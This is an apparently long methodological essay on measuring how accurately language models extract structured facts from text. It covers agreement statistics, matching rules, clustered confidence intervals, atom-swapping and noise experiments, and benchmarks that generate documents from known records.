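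But AC1 can also be too high. If a script that prints "yes" 286 times replaced the model in the invented audit, raw agreement would still be 99.3% and AC1 would still be 0.99, but kappa would fall to zero. Zero seems the fairer score for a script that reads nothing. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites an objection by Vach and Gerke that swapping kappa for AC1 changes the underlying model instead of repairing the original measure. It also points out that chance agreement is never observed, so its value depends on an assumption about how the readers would otherwise have answered. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1 side by side, which at least shows how much the score depends on that assumption.

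The assumption fits especially poorly in an audit against a direct readout, because the program never guesses. It is more useful to report the model's agreement separately for the program's "yes" and "no" answers. In the invented audit, the model matches 283 of the program's 284 "yes" answers and one of its two "no" answers. These counts show that the audit contains almost no evidence about the model's agreement on "no" answers.

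For extracted atoms, two error rates matter most:

```
false-null rate = false nulls / cells where the readout has an answer
false-fill rate = false fills / cells where the readout is null
```

Mara's diary, wristband and timesheet give a false-null rate of one in two and a false-fill rate of one in one. Three cells are too few to conclude anything, but separating the two rates is very informative in larger studies. Schroeder and colleagues report enough detail to estimate a rate close to the false-fill rate. For variables that required sorting a study into categories, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave an answer in about 81% of the cells that the human coder had marked "not reported". For facts stated outright in the studies, it did so in about 29%. Precision was still about 0.9 in both cases because "not reported" cells were fairly rare, particularly among the categorised variables.

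Which error matters more depends on the use. The software-engineering study reports "lost evidence" (relevant papers that a model wrongly excludes) separately from its agreement scores. A reviewer will usually catch an irrelevant paper later, but never sees one that the model has excluded.

The published rates for the personal-memory audit are not enough to calculate kappa, which requires a table for each question counting every pairing of extracted and readout labels, with null either included as a label or left out. Yang and colleagues report only the share of labels that match, but the released atoms are enough to build the tables. Each of the 18 questions would need its own kappa, because pooling them would make chance agreement look very low, since an answer about sleep can never match an answer about food. Kappa would be undefined for some question–source pairs because both readers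 always return null.

The missing tables could make a large difference to kappa. Agreement excluding nulls is about 91.3%, which would give a kappa of 0.86 if chance agreement were 40% but only 0.57 if it were 80%. Chance agreement could well be high for the planner, because its optimistic entries may give most people the same answer.

### What counts as a match

All of these measures require deciding whether two answers are the same, and that decision can affect the score more than the model does. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, rescored a model's stored responses to grade-school maths problems, changing only the rule for picking the final answer out of the text. Measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

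The personal-memory audit uses the simplest rule and counts a match only when the two labels are identical. This works because every question has a closed list of answers, though formatting can still matter. In the prompt for answering the questions directly, Yang and colleagues tell models to write "20_or_more", not "20 or more".

An exact rule treats all mistakes as equally bad. For Taylor's home-cooked meals, "40 to 69" and "under 40" would count the same against a readout of "70 or more", even though one is much further off. Fifteen of the 18 questions have ordered answers like these, so the audit could have given partial credit. *PrivDev* (2026) prints the usual quadratic formula, where *a* and *b* are the positions of the two answers on the scale:

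```
credit = 1 − ((a − b) / (highest − lowest))²
```

With three bins, an answer in the neighbouring bin earns 0.75 credit and one at the opposite end earns none. With four bins, a neighbouring answer earns 0.89, so the same error loses less credit on a finer scale. The score also depends on the formula for credit. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extraction from court judgments, reports a kappa of 0.91 for one set of counts when credit falls in proportion to distance, and 0.85 when it falls with the square of the distance.

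Partial credit can also make a consistent mistake look minor. In the geospatial study, the raters' largest disagreements were all one level apart at the same boundary, and the weighted kappa was 0.912. The paper treats these as small differences in calibration, which is reasonable for a rating scale. But if an extractor always put people on the wrong side of the same cut-off, the cause might be a misread rule, which would be worth knowing. Null and answers such as "no plans" don't fit the formula either, because they have no position on the scale.

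Numerical values need a common unit and a tolerance that applies to each cell instead of the average. Young and colleagues converted session lengths to minutes and found 19 trials with usable values. Two models matched the expert exactly on all 19, while Llama was off by 2.42 minutes on average. Llama's root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, was 8.14 minutes. Together, these two figures imply that Llama was off by at least 27 minutes on one or more trials. A single error of that size accounts for more than half of Llama's total error in minutes, although the paper describes the divergence as systematic.

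Exact matching can fail badly on free text. When the four models named the part of the brain that each trial targeted, their answers matched as strings only 48.6% of the time, partly because some wrote "M1" and others "primary motor cortex". Young and colleagues then applied a fixed list of synonyms, which raised agreement to 93.9% on the 33 trials that named a target and to 97.0% on all 67. The higher figure is exactly what would result if every model correctly returned nothing for the other 34 trials, so it includes many matches between two nulls. The list also covers the wordings that the models produced, which may make the scoring somewhat generous, so it helps that Young and colleagues published it.

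Correct answers can look different for reasons other than synonyms. Singh audited published claims that a compressed model, one stored in less memory, performs as well as the original. Two sessions of a language-model agent extracted the details, the second without access to the first one's output. On the eleven sources that both sessions covered, they agreed on every entry in two categorical fields. For the numeric fields, which the agents had filled in as free text, comparing strings would have given 11% agreement.

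That disagreement was almost entirely about which tasks to record. One session tended to record every task in a source's results, while the other recorded only the task attached to the quoted claim. For one paper, the first session listed score changes on five tasks and the second listed only one of them. Singh checked every discrepancy against the cited table and found no conflicting values. He published no agreement rate for those fields because any rate would have depended on a scoring rule invented afterwards.

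### How precise the rate is

The personal-memory audit's 93.08% comes from 43,200 cells, which sounds like enough to make sampling error negligible. If the cells were independent, the 95% margin would be:

```
1.96 × √(0.9308 × 0.0692 / 43,200) ≈ 0.0024, or 0.24 points either side
```

But the cells come in clusters of 90, one cluster for each of the 480 test people (strictly, each combination of person and random seed). The model produces all 90 atoms for a person in one response, and several questions draw on the same records. If it misunderstands how somebody's working hours appear in the text, it can get several cells wrong at once. A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cells in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. Assuming a correlation of 0.05:

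```
1 + 89 × 0.05 = 5.45
0.24 × √5.45 ≈ 0.56 points either side
```

With a correlation of 0.05, the 43,200 cells carry about as much information as 7,900 independent ones. The 0.05 is an assumption, but the four seeds give it some support. If the cells were independent, the rates for four batches of this size would typically span about half a point. They span 1.28 points, close to the roughly 1.2 expected with a correlation of 0.05. Four batches are limited evidence, but they make complete independence look unlikely.

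A bootstrap is a better approach because it doesn't require assuming a correlation. For the accuracy of final answers, Yang and colleagues draw 480 people at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the accuracy. They do this 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Each person's answers stay together in every draw. They report no such interval for the extraction audit, but anyone could calculate one from the released atoms.

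It is easy to overlook clustering when calculating confidence intervals. Young and colleagues' accuracy intervals fit a sample of 268 independent answers (four models times 67 trials). But all four models read the same trials, and all four failed on the invasive one, so their answers aren't independent. For the targeted part of the brain, the paper gives an accuracy of 95.5%, with an interval of 92% to 97%. Counting only the 67 trials as independent would widen the interval to roughly 88% to 98%.

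Comparing two extractors on the same cells requires a different calculation, which depends on how often exactly one of them is right. Singh gives a formula for the number of items needed to show that two models' accuracies are within a margin *m* of each other. For the usual error rates, it comes to about 6.2*d*/*m*², where *d* is the share of items on which exactly one model is right. The formula assumes that items are independent and that the models' true accuracies are equal. If *d* is 10% and *m* is two percentage points, the test needs about 1,550 items, or more if the items are clustered. Two models with the same accuracy can still get different items right. Of the 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models that Singh collected, 145 showed identical accuracy, and in 128 of those the models got different items right.

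The 0.24 and 0.56 margins describe what would happen if the same generator produced more people and the model answered the same 18 questions about them. They don't cover new questions. With nulls left out and results averaged over the three groups of people, GPT-5.4's agreement ranges from about 80% to 98.5% across the questions, with a standard deviation of about 6.2 points. If the 18 questions were a random sample from a larger pool, the margin on their average would be about 3 points either side, several times larger than the margin for new people. But they aren't a random sample, since Yang and colleagues designed most of them around particular kinds of conflict between sources. For a single new question, the range from 80% to 98.5% is probably a better guide than any of these margins.

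New wording is a bigger problem, because the audit gives no way to estimate its effect. Every document comes from fixed templates, so each tracker entry has the same form as "Sleep: bed 23:39, wake 07:58, 7.8 hours." The audit has thousands of these entries but only one phrasing, so it can't be used to calculate how much results vary with wording. Generating ten times as many people would reduce the 0.56 to about 0.18 but add no new sentence patterns.

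## Experiments that replace or corrupt the extracted atoms

An agreement rate counts disagreements but doesn't show how they affect the final answer. In the sleep example, one resolver gave Mara's wristband priority over her diary. The audit counts a misreading of either source as one disagreement, but with that resolver, only a misread wristband can make the final answer wrong.

In *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026) tested optical character recognition (OCR) systems, which turn page images into text, by feeding their output into the same question-answering pipeline. On watermarked pages, average reading accuracy was 80.5% and the pipeline answered 90.2% of questions correctly. On pages where formatting such as colour or strikethrough carried meaning, reading accuracy was slightly higher, at 82.9%, but the pipeline answered only 52.8% of questions correctly.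 In one contract, somebody had crossed out a 90-day deadline and written in a 60-day one. The OCR kept all the words but lost the crossing-out, so the pipeline couldn't tell which deadline applied.

One response is to weight errors by how serious they seem. In *ParseBench-2*, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take at least ten points out of 100 off a page's score for any critical error, such as a changed amount on a form, however long the page is. They describe this policy as "expert judgment, not a measurement". Measuring how much errors affect the final answers requires running the same resolver on two sets of atoms and comparing the results.

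Counting the wrong answers that follow a misreading is a poor substitute for these experiments. *Show Me the Answer* (2026) tests a system that finds items on dashboards by first cropping a region and then searching inside it. Of 38 errors in the first step, 24 led to a wrong result, which the paper reports as a propagation rate of 63.2%. But the system also failed in 150 of the 376 cases where the first step was correct, or 39.9%, so the failure rate was only 23 points higher after a first-step error. Even that difference may overstate the effect of first-step errors, since an image that is hard to crop is probably also hard to search.

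### Two resolvers and two sets of atoms

Yang and colleagues swapped the atoms under two resolvers. The first, DSNBF (difficulty-stratified naive Bayes fusion), learns from people whose true answers are known. For each question and source, it estimates how often the source gives each answer when the truth is, say, "40 to 69". It then scores every possible answer *v* for a new person and picks the highest:

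```
score(v) = P(v) × product over non-null sources of P(source's atom | truth is v)
```

DSNBF keeps separate estimates for the three groups of people in the data and infers a new person's group from the pattern of all that person's atoms. The second resolver is GPT-5.4, which receives the atoms in a prompt and has no labelled cases to learn from.

The example of Taylor Ellis shows how the two can differ. Of Taylor's 92 meals, 52 were home-cooked, or 56.5%, so the correct answer is "40 to 69". Only the profile gave that answer, and three other sources gave "70 or more". DSNBF answered correctly, while GPT-5.4 gave the same answer as the three sources. The model's extraction matched the program's on all five of Taylor's atoms, so extraction played no part in GPT-5.4's mistake. Yang and colleagues chose the example by rules that required DSNBF to be right and at least one leading language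 model to be wrong, so it can't show how often this happens.

The full test set has 8,640 final answers, 18 for each of 480 people. The table gives the percentage that each resolver got right:

| Resolver | Readout atoms | Extracted atoms | Cost of extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSNBF | 82.3 | 80.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.5 | 71.4 | 2.1 |
| DSNBF's lead | 8.8 | 8.9 | |

Using extracted atoms costs about two points under either resolver, and using GPT-5.4 instead of DSNBF costs almost nine points with either set of atoms. The gap between the best and worst combinations is 82.3 − 71.4 = 10.9 points. Averaging each effect over its two measurements divides the gap as follows:

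```
resolver: (8.8 + 8.9) / 2 = 8.85    8.85 / 10.9 ≈ 81%
input:    (2.0 + 2.1) / 2 = 2.05    2.05 / 10.9 ≈ 19%
```

The 81% is a share of the gap between two systems, not the share of GPT-5.4's errors caused by poor reasoning about conflicts. One system learned from 216 labelled people in each seed and the other had only a prompt, so some of the 81% comes from having those labels. In a separate test on one seed, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 three solved examples per question, and its accuracy when answering directly from the prose rose from 68.9% to 75.4%.

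The percentages also depend heavily on which resolvers one compares. A majority vote scores 69.5% on readout atoms and 68.8% on extracted ones, and the same calculation for DSNBF and the majority vote gives the input a share of 10%. A simpler version of DSNBF that doesn't separate the three groups scores 82.1% and 79.8%, and comparing DSNBF with that version gives the input a share of 86%. All three comparisons use the same extracted atoms, so the drop in points is more useful than the 19%.

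The share of errors that comes from early steps differs in other pipelines. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) tested a pipeline that sorts and groups peer-review comments before judging them. Entries with faults in the earlier steps accounted for only 15.7% of the final errors on one path and 3.2% on another. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) found that separating perception from reasoning on abstract visual puzzles helped almost entirely by reducing perception errors. However, its method attributes each failure only to the earliest step that went wrong, so if a model misreads a puzzle's examples and then also reasons badly, it counts only the misreading.

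The two-point loss might be smaller if Yang and colleagues had trained DSNBF on extracted atoms. They fitted it on readout atoms in both conditions and changed only the test people's atoms, so it could not learn GPT-5.4's regular mistakes. Someone with only the text would have to train on extracted atoms anyway.

### Where the cost falls

A two-point drop in accuracy means about 170 fewer correct answers. The audit found roughly 2,990 disagreements, so the net loss is one correct answer for every 17 or 18 disagreements.

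The agreement rates do not predict where the losses occur. Yang and colleagues report DSNBF's accuracy on each family of questions for both sets of atoms, but in separate tables. The table below combines them, averaging over the three groups of people where necessary. The agreement column compares GPT-5.4 with the program, excluding nulls.

| Questions | Agreement | DSNBF, readout | DSNBF, extracted | Change |
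|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour against profile (B2, B3) | 91.8 | 96.8 | 91.4 | −5.4 |
| Sources that conflict on a quantity (A1–A3) | 91.3 | 87.5 | 83.6 | −3.9 |
| Plans against reality (C2, C3) | 88.9 | 81.6 | 78.3 | −3.3 |
| Common factors (E1, E2) | 88.3 | 83.1 | 80.7 | −2.4 |
| Controls (Ctrl1, Ctrl2) | 97.6 | 85.7 | 84.9 | −0.8 |
| Missing records (F1–F3) | 90.1 | 77.9 | 77.2 | −0.7 |
| Changes over time (D1, D2) | 94.9 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 0.0 |
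| Motives (G1, G2) | 92.0 | 63.5 | 64.0 | +0.5 |

The model agrees with the program slightly less often on missing records than on comparisons with the profile, yet extraction lowers DSNBF's score by only 0.7 points on missing records and by 5.4 on comparisons. F2 and G2 were two of the three questions that Yang and colleagues identified as having low agreement, but scores for the families containing them barely fall. Each family has only 960 or 1,440 answers, so differences of about a point may be chance, but the gap of almost five points between missing records and comparisons is less likely to be.

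The profile questions probably lose so much because each depends mainly on one source. A much simpler method, which answers each question by copying the atom from the source that was most accurate on it in training, gets 96.4% of the profile questions right on readout atoms, almost as many as DSNBF. If the model misreads that source, the others may do little to correct the error. On the questions about motives, DSNBF gets only 63.5% right even on readout atoms, so a misread atom often replaces one that was already a poor guide to the answer.

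### When the resolver may abstain

Extraction errors lower accuracy more when DSNBF can decline to answer, which it does unless its most probable answer is far enough ahead of the second. With readout atoms, it answers 77.2% of questions and gets 88.8% of those right. With extracted atoms, it answers 78.3% and gets 85.3% of those right, a loss of 3.5 points, compared with 2.0 when it can't decline.

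The slightly higher number of answers explains only part of this, because accuracy would fall by only about 1.2 points even if all the additional answers were wrong. A more likely explanation is that some misreadings make a wrong answer look clear. Abstaining protects against visible conflicts between sources, but nothing in an extracted atom shows that the model misread the text.

The change looks larger as a relative increase in errors. When DSNBF can abstain, the error rate on the questions it answers rises from 11.2% to 14.7%, or by almost a third. When it must answer every question, the rate rises from 17.7% to 19.7%, or by about a ninth. Extraction is therefore a bigger concern than the two-point figure suggests when a system is allowed to abstain because mistakes are serious.

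### Random errors cost more than real ones

Yang and colleagues also corrupted the readout atoms on purpose. They replaced a fixed share of the test people's atoms with labels drawn at random, leaving the training data clean:

| Share of atoms selected | DSNBF | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.3 | 69.5 |
| 10% | 74.8 | 65.6 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 61.0 |
| 30% | 59.7 | 55.9 |
| 50% | 42.3 | 45.2 |

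Always giving each question's most common answer scores 57.1%, so at 30% noise DSNBF gains very little from its sources. At 50% noise it scores well below that baseline, because it still gives the sources as much weight as it did when their atoms were clean. The simpler version without the three groups is more accurate than DSNBF at 10% noise and above, because the extra detail that helps DSNBF with clean atoms makes it less accurate when many of them are wrong.

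It isn't entirely clear how many atoms a 10% flip changes. The usual definition of symmetric noise, which *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) gives, always replaces a label with a different one. Yang and colleagues describe flips to "uniformly random labels", which could include the original. Eleven of the questions have three possible answers and seven have four, so if the draw can return the original, the share that really changes is:

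```
10% × (11 × 2/3 + 7 × 3/4) / 18 ≈ 7.0%
```

In the audit, GPT-5.4 differed from the program on 6.9% of all cells, or about 8.7% excluding nulls. The losses in the table grow almost in proportion to the noise, so scaling them to 8.7% is reasonable. At that rate, DSNBF would lose about 6.5 points to random errors if every flip changes the label, and about 9.3 if some don't. It lost 2.0 points to GPT-5.4's actual errors. Majority voting shows a similar gap, losing 3.9 points to a 10% flip and only 0.7 to real extraction.

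The paper doesn't specify whether the random flips also turned nulls into answers. If they did, some of the 7.5-point loss comes from these false fills, which seem to be fairly rare in the real extraction. But unless the false fills were very damaging, real errors must differ from random ones in some way that makes them less harmful.

The paper doesn't test what that difference is, though a few explanations seem plausible. When a count is close to a cut-off, a model that is off by one will choose the neighbouring answer, while a random flip is equally likely to choose the opposite end of the scale. Many sources in DSNBF's training data give neighbouring answers, so it can treat such an answer as weak evidence for the truth. A false null also does less harm than a confident wrong label because DSNBF skips that source. The model's errors may affect atoms that were already misleading, or several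 may affect the same question, where they can spoil only one answer.

*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) provides some indirect evidence on errors near boundaries. It corrupted the labels used to train classifiers, placing the errors either close to the boundary between classes or at random. With similar numbers of wrong labels, boundary errors were never significantly worse than random ones, and at two noise levels they left the classifier 1.4 and 1.9 points more accurate. However, these errors were in training labels, while the personal-memory experiment corrupted atoms only at test time.

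A more realistic noise test would copy the pattern of GPT-5.4's mistakes. *On Revisiting Entropy* describes a version for images, in which a classifier's confusions determine how likely each wrong label is. *OCR Hinders RAG* (2024) built its noise from the errors of real OCR systems and applied it at three levels. For the personal-memory data, one could count how often GPT-5.4 turns each readout label into each other label or null, then apply those changes to randomly chosen people. A loss close to two points would suggest that GPT-5.4's mistakes cause little loss because of the kind of mistakes they are, while a loss closer to seven would suggest that the reason is which people they affect.

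Until somebody runs such a test, the 10% result is best treated as a warning about unstructured errors, not as a forecast of how much harm errors would do at a 90% agreement rate. The finding that the real errors did little harm applies only to these final answers, since consistent mistakes can still bias a later statistical analysis.

### Swapping the extractor

In a second test with real errors, Yang and colleagues kept the fitted resolvers unchanged and replaced GPT-5.4's extracted atoms with Gemini 3.1 Pro's. DSNBF fell 0.7 points, from 80.3% to 79.6%, and majority voting fell 1.3 points. The method that copies one source per question fell 2.3 points, from 77.2% to 74.9%, because it has no other source to make up for an error.

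DSNBF loses 2.7 points when it uses Gemini's extraction instead of the readout atoms. Excluding nulls, Gemini differs from the program on about 10.9% of atoms. With either extractor, DSNBF therefore loses about a quarter of a point for each percentage point of disagreement. The loss per percentage point is at least three times as large for random flips. Two extractors of similar quality are too few to establish a rule, and the rate could be quite different for a weaker model.

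DSNBF again loses little accuracy when it must answer every question, but more when it may abstain. With Gemini's atoms, it answers 79.3% of questions and gets 83.1% of those right, compared with 88.8% right when it uses atoms from the direct readout. Its error rate on the questions it answers is therefore about 1.5 times as high with Gemini's atoms.

Extracted atoms sometimes did as well as the readout atoms, or better. One resolver, which partly corrects each source for an assumed direction of bias, scored 72.0% with either readout atoms or GPT-5.4's extracted atoms, and 72.4% with Gemini's. When Gemini acted as the resolver on one seed, it scored 75.5% on extracted atoms and 74.6% on readout atoms. Neither gain is good evidence that extraction improves scores, because the first changed sign between seeds and the second is about 19 answers out of 2,160.

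Still, a misreading can help. If GPT-5.4 had missed two home-cooked meals in Taylor's exaggerated self-report, the audit would have recorded an extraction error, even though the new atom, "40 to 69", would have been true. In the OCR experiment, by contrast, no system's output led to better answers than the correct text did. Sun and colleagues used documents that contained the right answer, while Yang and colleagues deliberately distorted their sources.

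### When no source gives the true answer

For 93.2% of the 8,640 questions, at least one readout atom is the correct final answer. Yang and colleagues call this share source reachability, and they calculate it without a language model. The audit's similar figure of 93.08% measures something different, the share of 43,200 cells on which the model and the program gave the same atom. A perfect extractor would raise the audit figure to 100% but would not change source reachability.

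No one could expect to reach 93.2% by choosing among the sources, since that would require knowing which source to believe every time. But 93.2% isn't a strict upper limit, because DSNBF can infer an answer that no source gives if it has learned that a particular combination of wrong answers usually occurs when that answer is correct.

The remaining 591 questions, on which no readout atom is correct, produce a result that seems to favour extraction. DSNBF gets 36.0% of them right from readout atoms and 53.5% from extracted atoms:

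| Questions | Number | DSNBF, readout | DSNBF, extracted | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some readout atom is true | 8,049 | 85.7 | 82.3 | about −274 |
| No readout atom is true | 591 | 36.0 | 53.5 | about +103 |

This is a selection effect. The second row contains only questions on which every readout atom is wrong or null, so a misreading there can make an atom true but has no true atom to replace. Even a different wrong atom may help if DSNBF has learned to associate it with the truth. In the first row, misreadings can replace true atoms, and DSNBF loses more answers there than it gains in the second. The net loss of about 170 answers is the same two points as before. If Yang and colleagues had instead selected the questions on which no extracted atom was true, the comparison would have favoured the direct readout.

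GPT-5.4 shows the effect at much lower accuracy. As a resolver, it answers 1.2% of the 591 questions correctly from readout atoms and 5.9% from extracted ones. It rarely chooses an answer that none of the sources gives, so it depends almost entirely on misreadings to supply the correct answer.

Any experiment that selects failures and then changes the input needs to measure how many would be corrected without the change. *ChemExplain* (2026) took chemistry questions that models had answered wrongly and added verified descriptions of the structures, the relevant chemical knowledge, or both. The additions fixed most of the errors that came from misperceiving a structure or lacking a fact. For errors in judging which feature was mainly responsible for an effect, adding both raised the correction rate from 14.0% to 19.0% for one model and from 12.0% to 16.0% for another. Most of these corrections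 happened without the added information, so reporting only the 19.0% and 16.0% would overstate its benefit.

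## Benchmarks that write documents from known records

The personal-memory audit used fixed templates, so its 93% measures how well a model reads one style of prose. Other researchers also start from records whose values they know, but turn them into more varied documents, such as emails, fund schedules and long reports. This makes the test more realistic, but it may count mistakes made in writing the documents as extraction errors.

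### Three ways to write the document

For *LLMStructBench*, Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write both the records and the text. GPT-4o first filled in JSON objects for five office scenarios: support tickets, sick leave, project extensions, conference registrations and equipment loans. It then turned each object into an email. The researchers checked the pairs by hand, removed or corrected faulty ones, and kept 199 for each scenario, or 995 in all. The records are small, with about five to nine values each. The extractor receives the email, one solved example and a schema listing the fields and their types, and has to return the object. The paper contrasts its data with "LLM-synthesized narratives", although GPT-4o wrote the emails.

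In *ExtractBench*, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) used programs to print test documents too long for anyone to label by hand, such as a list of unclaimed property with 26,725 rows. They started from a real filing and either copied its records or generated new ones in the same style. A coding agent studied the filing's fonts and columns, then wrote code to print the records as a similar-looking PDF.

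Zhang and colleagues describe the values as exact by construction because the code that prints the documents doesn't paraphrase. But the code can have bugs. For example, a name too long for its column can be cut off on the page but remain complete in the record. The researchers check for this clipping automatically. They also run several extraction systems on the finished document, because disagreements between the systems can reveal other bugs.

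These printed lists are one part of ExtractBench's 370 documents. The benchmark also includes real business documents and scanned forms. Labels for the business documents come from agreement between extraction systems, with a review of disputed values, while people checked the scanned forms field by field. The paper breaks its results down by length, task, scan quality, table structure and business domain, but it doesn't score printed lists and real documents separately, so readers can't tell from the results which kind is easier.

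In *Beyond Tables*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately made the text difficult. Their benchmark, Doc2DB-Bench, takes its records from BIRD and Spider, two collections of databases that researchers use to test how well models write queries. Agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first decide how each fact should appear. A balance of 18,524,000 might become "18,524 in thousands". A document might convey that Alice works on Project X by mentioning in one place that she leads the Mobile Team and in another that the team manages Project X.

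Other agents arrange these facts and write the document block by block, adding irrelevant background and stray headers. The 203 documents average about 43,000 tokens. The extractor has to rebuild the database, including the tables that link people, companies or projects to each other.

### What the scores count

All three benchmarks report F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, but they count a correct field differently:

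| Benchmark | Writer | Check on the text | What counts as correct | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMStructBench | GPT-4o | Review by hand | Exact matches, with part credit for similar strings | 96% |
| ExtractBench (printed lists) | Code from a coding agent | Automatic checks and trial extractions | Exact matches after tidying dates and spaces, with few exceptions | 95.6% (all documents) |
| Doc2DB-Bench | Gemini 2.5 Pro agents | Coverage check, re-extraction and seven PhD candidates | Exact numbers, or strings at least 90% similar | 75.3% |

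GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 3 27B both scored 96% on LLMStructBench, but each reproduced only about 52% of the records without any error. A quarter of the score is for returning the right field names, which the schema in the prompt already lists. Strings that differ from the record by up to a tenth get full credit, and less similar ones can still get almost half credit.

The count of faulty records puts a limit on how many values can have matched exactly. With GPT-4o as the extractor, 473 of the 995 records had at least one error:

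```
values in all 995 records: about 6,380
smallest possible error rate: 473 / 6,380 ≈ 7.4%
```

At most about 93% of the values were therefore exactly right, and fewer if some records had several errors. Some of the errors may come from how the documents were written, though. The support-ticket scenario includes a free-text description of the problem. In one email, an employee is "currently unable to access the shared drives due to a permission error". A reader who understood this still couldn't know whether the record uses those exact words or a shorter version.

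The benchmarks also score empty fields differently. ExtractBench gives credit for correctly leaving a field blank, and some of its tax forms have more than 1,300 fields, many of them for optional schedules. Doc2DB-Bench counts only cells that contain something, so handling blanks well raises an extractor's score in ExtractBench but not in Doc2DB-Bench.

Forcing a model to follow the schema can turn missing answers into wrong ones. Tenckhoff and colleagues compared requesting a format only in the prompt with also enforcing it through the software that ran the model. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, an open-weight model, enforcement almost eliminated missing values, but the number of completely correct records fell from 433 to 364. Wrong values may also be harder for a reviewer to notice than missing ones.

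GPT-5.4, the main extractor in the personal-memory audit, had the best overall score on Doc2DB-Bench, at 75.3%. It scored 80.1% on tables describing individual entities and 72.3% on tables linking them, even though it was given the correct entity tables before it attempted the links. Claude Opus 4.6 did better on entities (84.9%) but much worse on links (63.2%). These scores aren't directly comparable with the 93% in the personal-memory audit, where the model chose from a short list of answers and could match the program by returning null. They do suggest that high agreement on short, regular entries is weak evidence of how well a model will extract facts stated indirectly in long documents.

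GPT-5.4's entity score was 56.8% on documents with deliberate difficulties and 74.2% on those without. Both figures are below its overall entity score, so Liang and colleagues must have calculated them differently. The large gap between them still suggests that how a writer presents a value matters a great deal.

ExtractBench found a different problem in mid-2026 models. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages, 27.9% on those longer than 50 pages, and 1.5% on tables with more than a thousand rows. It mostly left out rows rather than misreading them. Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which could write and run its own parsing code, scored 87.8% on the largest tables. The personal-memory audit wouldn't reveal this weakness, since it requires only 90 short answers per person.

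LlamaExtract, a commercial product, came first in ExtractBench with 95.6%. The company that sells it also produced the benchmark. In Doc2DB-Bench, LlamaExtract scored 49.1%. The tasks are very different and the versions may be too, so the two results don't contradict each other, but neither is a good measure of the product's general accuracy.

### Facts that never reach the page

A language model writes varied prose but may omit some of what the record contains. Tenckhoff and colleagues tried records with more levels of nesting and dropped them because the emails often left out many of the values. Their benchmark therefore contains only the kinds of record that GPT-4o could write up reasonably well. Even then, the checks may have missed some omissions. The loan schema has a field for the borrower's ID, but the paper's example email doesn't mention one. An extractor that read this email correctly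 would have to leave the field empty, even if the record contained an ID.

Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, measured this kind of loss directly. They generated records for 87 invented clients of social services and had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 turn them into 3,137 case notes. For each filled-in field they tested, they searched the note for its value or a known synonym.

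They divided the fields into two kinds. Concrete fields, such as housing status or the documents a client needs, should appear almost word for word. Soft fields, such as the type of visit, are meant to influence the writing without necessarily appearing in it. The results were:

| | Concrete fields | Soft fields | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values tested | 9,848 | 7,874 | 17,722 |
| Found by word search | 68.7% | 41.3% | 56.5% |
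| Present according to a language model | 91.7% | 68.2% | 81.3% |

The word search misses values that are worded unexpectedly. A second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, read the same notes and found 2,994 explicitly stated values that the search had missed, plus 1,592 paraphrases. It also rejected 129 of the search's matches because the matching words didn't convey the value. Nobody has checked the model's judgements against human ones on these notes, so its figure of 91.7% is an estimate of how many concrete facts made it into the notes. The true figure is probably closer to 91.7% than to the search's 68.7%, because a word search can miss many paraphrases.

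The losses vary widely between fields. The word search found 81.9% of document types but 57.3% of the services provided. It found 20.7% of visit types, which may not matter much because caseworkers told the researchers that real notes rarely state the type of visit either. The model also labeled 680 values, or 3.8%, as contradicted by the notes. The type of visit accounted for 502 of these and the location for 142, while every concrete field had a contradiction rate below 0.5%.

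Lin and colleagues list extraction among the intended uses of their notes. But if the second model is right, about 3,300 of the 17,722 values are missing from the text or contradicted by it. An extractor that read every note perfectly would disagree with the record on all of them. Restricting the test to concrete fields would help a lot, but about 8% of values would still be missing or contradicted, which is more than the total disagreement of 6.9% in the personal-memory audit.

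Their check also only looks for each of the record's values in the note, so it can't find claims that GPT-5.2 added. If GPT-5.2 mentions a housing application that isn't in the record, the benchmark counts a correct extraction of it as a false fill.

People also omit facts when they write from records, and one remedy is to correct the record instead of the text. *DART* (Nan et al., 2020) contains about 82,000 pairs of structured facts and sentences. For some of these, a program selected cells from a table and people wrote a sentence describing them. Reviewers then sometimes changed the selection of cells to match the sentence. *DART* also includes restaurant descriptions whose records other researchers had corrected automatically, because the descriptions omitted some facts and invented others. Correcting the record works for testing extraction, since the record only needs to match the text.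 But if a language model suggests the corrections, the record is no longer independent of how models interpret text.

Templates avoid most of these problems, because a programmer can check each one once, but they test an extractor on only a few sentence patterns. ExtractBench's printed PDFs are a reasonable compromise for tables, where layout causes much of the difficulty, but code that prints rows can't imitate a caseworker's prose.

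### Reading the text back

Researchers have graded text generators by comparing a record with values extracted from its text, and they have also used this comparison to train the generators. In *Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training*, Wang, Collins and colleagues (2023) trained two copies of T5, a small language model, one to write text from data and the other to recover data from text.

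Training alternated between two cycles. In the first, the writer model turned a set of facts into text, and the reader model learned to recover the facts from it. In the second, the reader model extracted facts from a human-written text, and the writer model learned to reproduce the text from them. Only the second model in each cycle was updated. After starting with 100 matched examples, the researchers could use these cycles to train on facts and texts that nobody had paired.

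Cycle training worked well. Two experts counted errors in the generated texts, which the paper reports per fact in the input:

| Training | Factual errors | Invented details | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 matched examples | 8.05% | 14.84% | 21.39% |
| The same examples plus cycle training | 0.49% | 2.57% | 3.36% |
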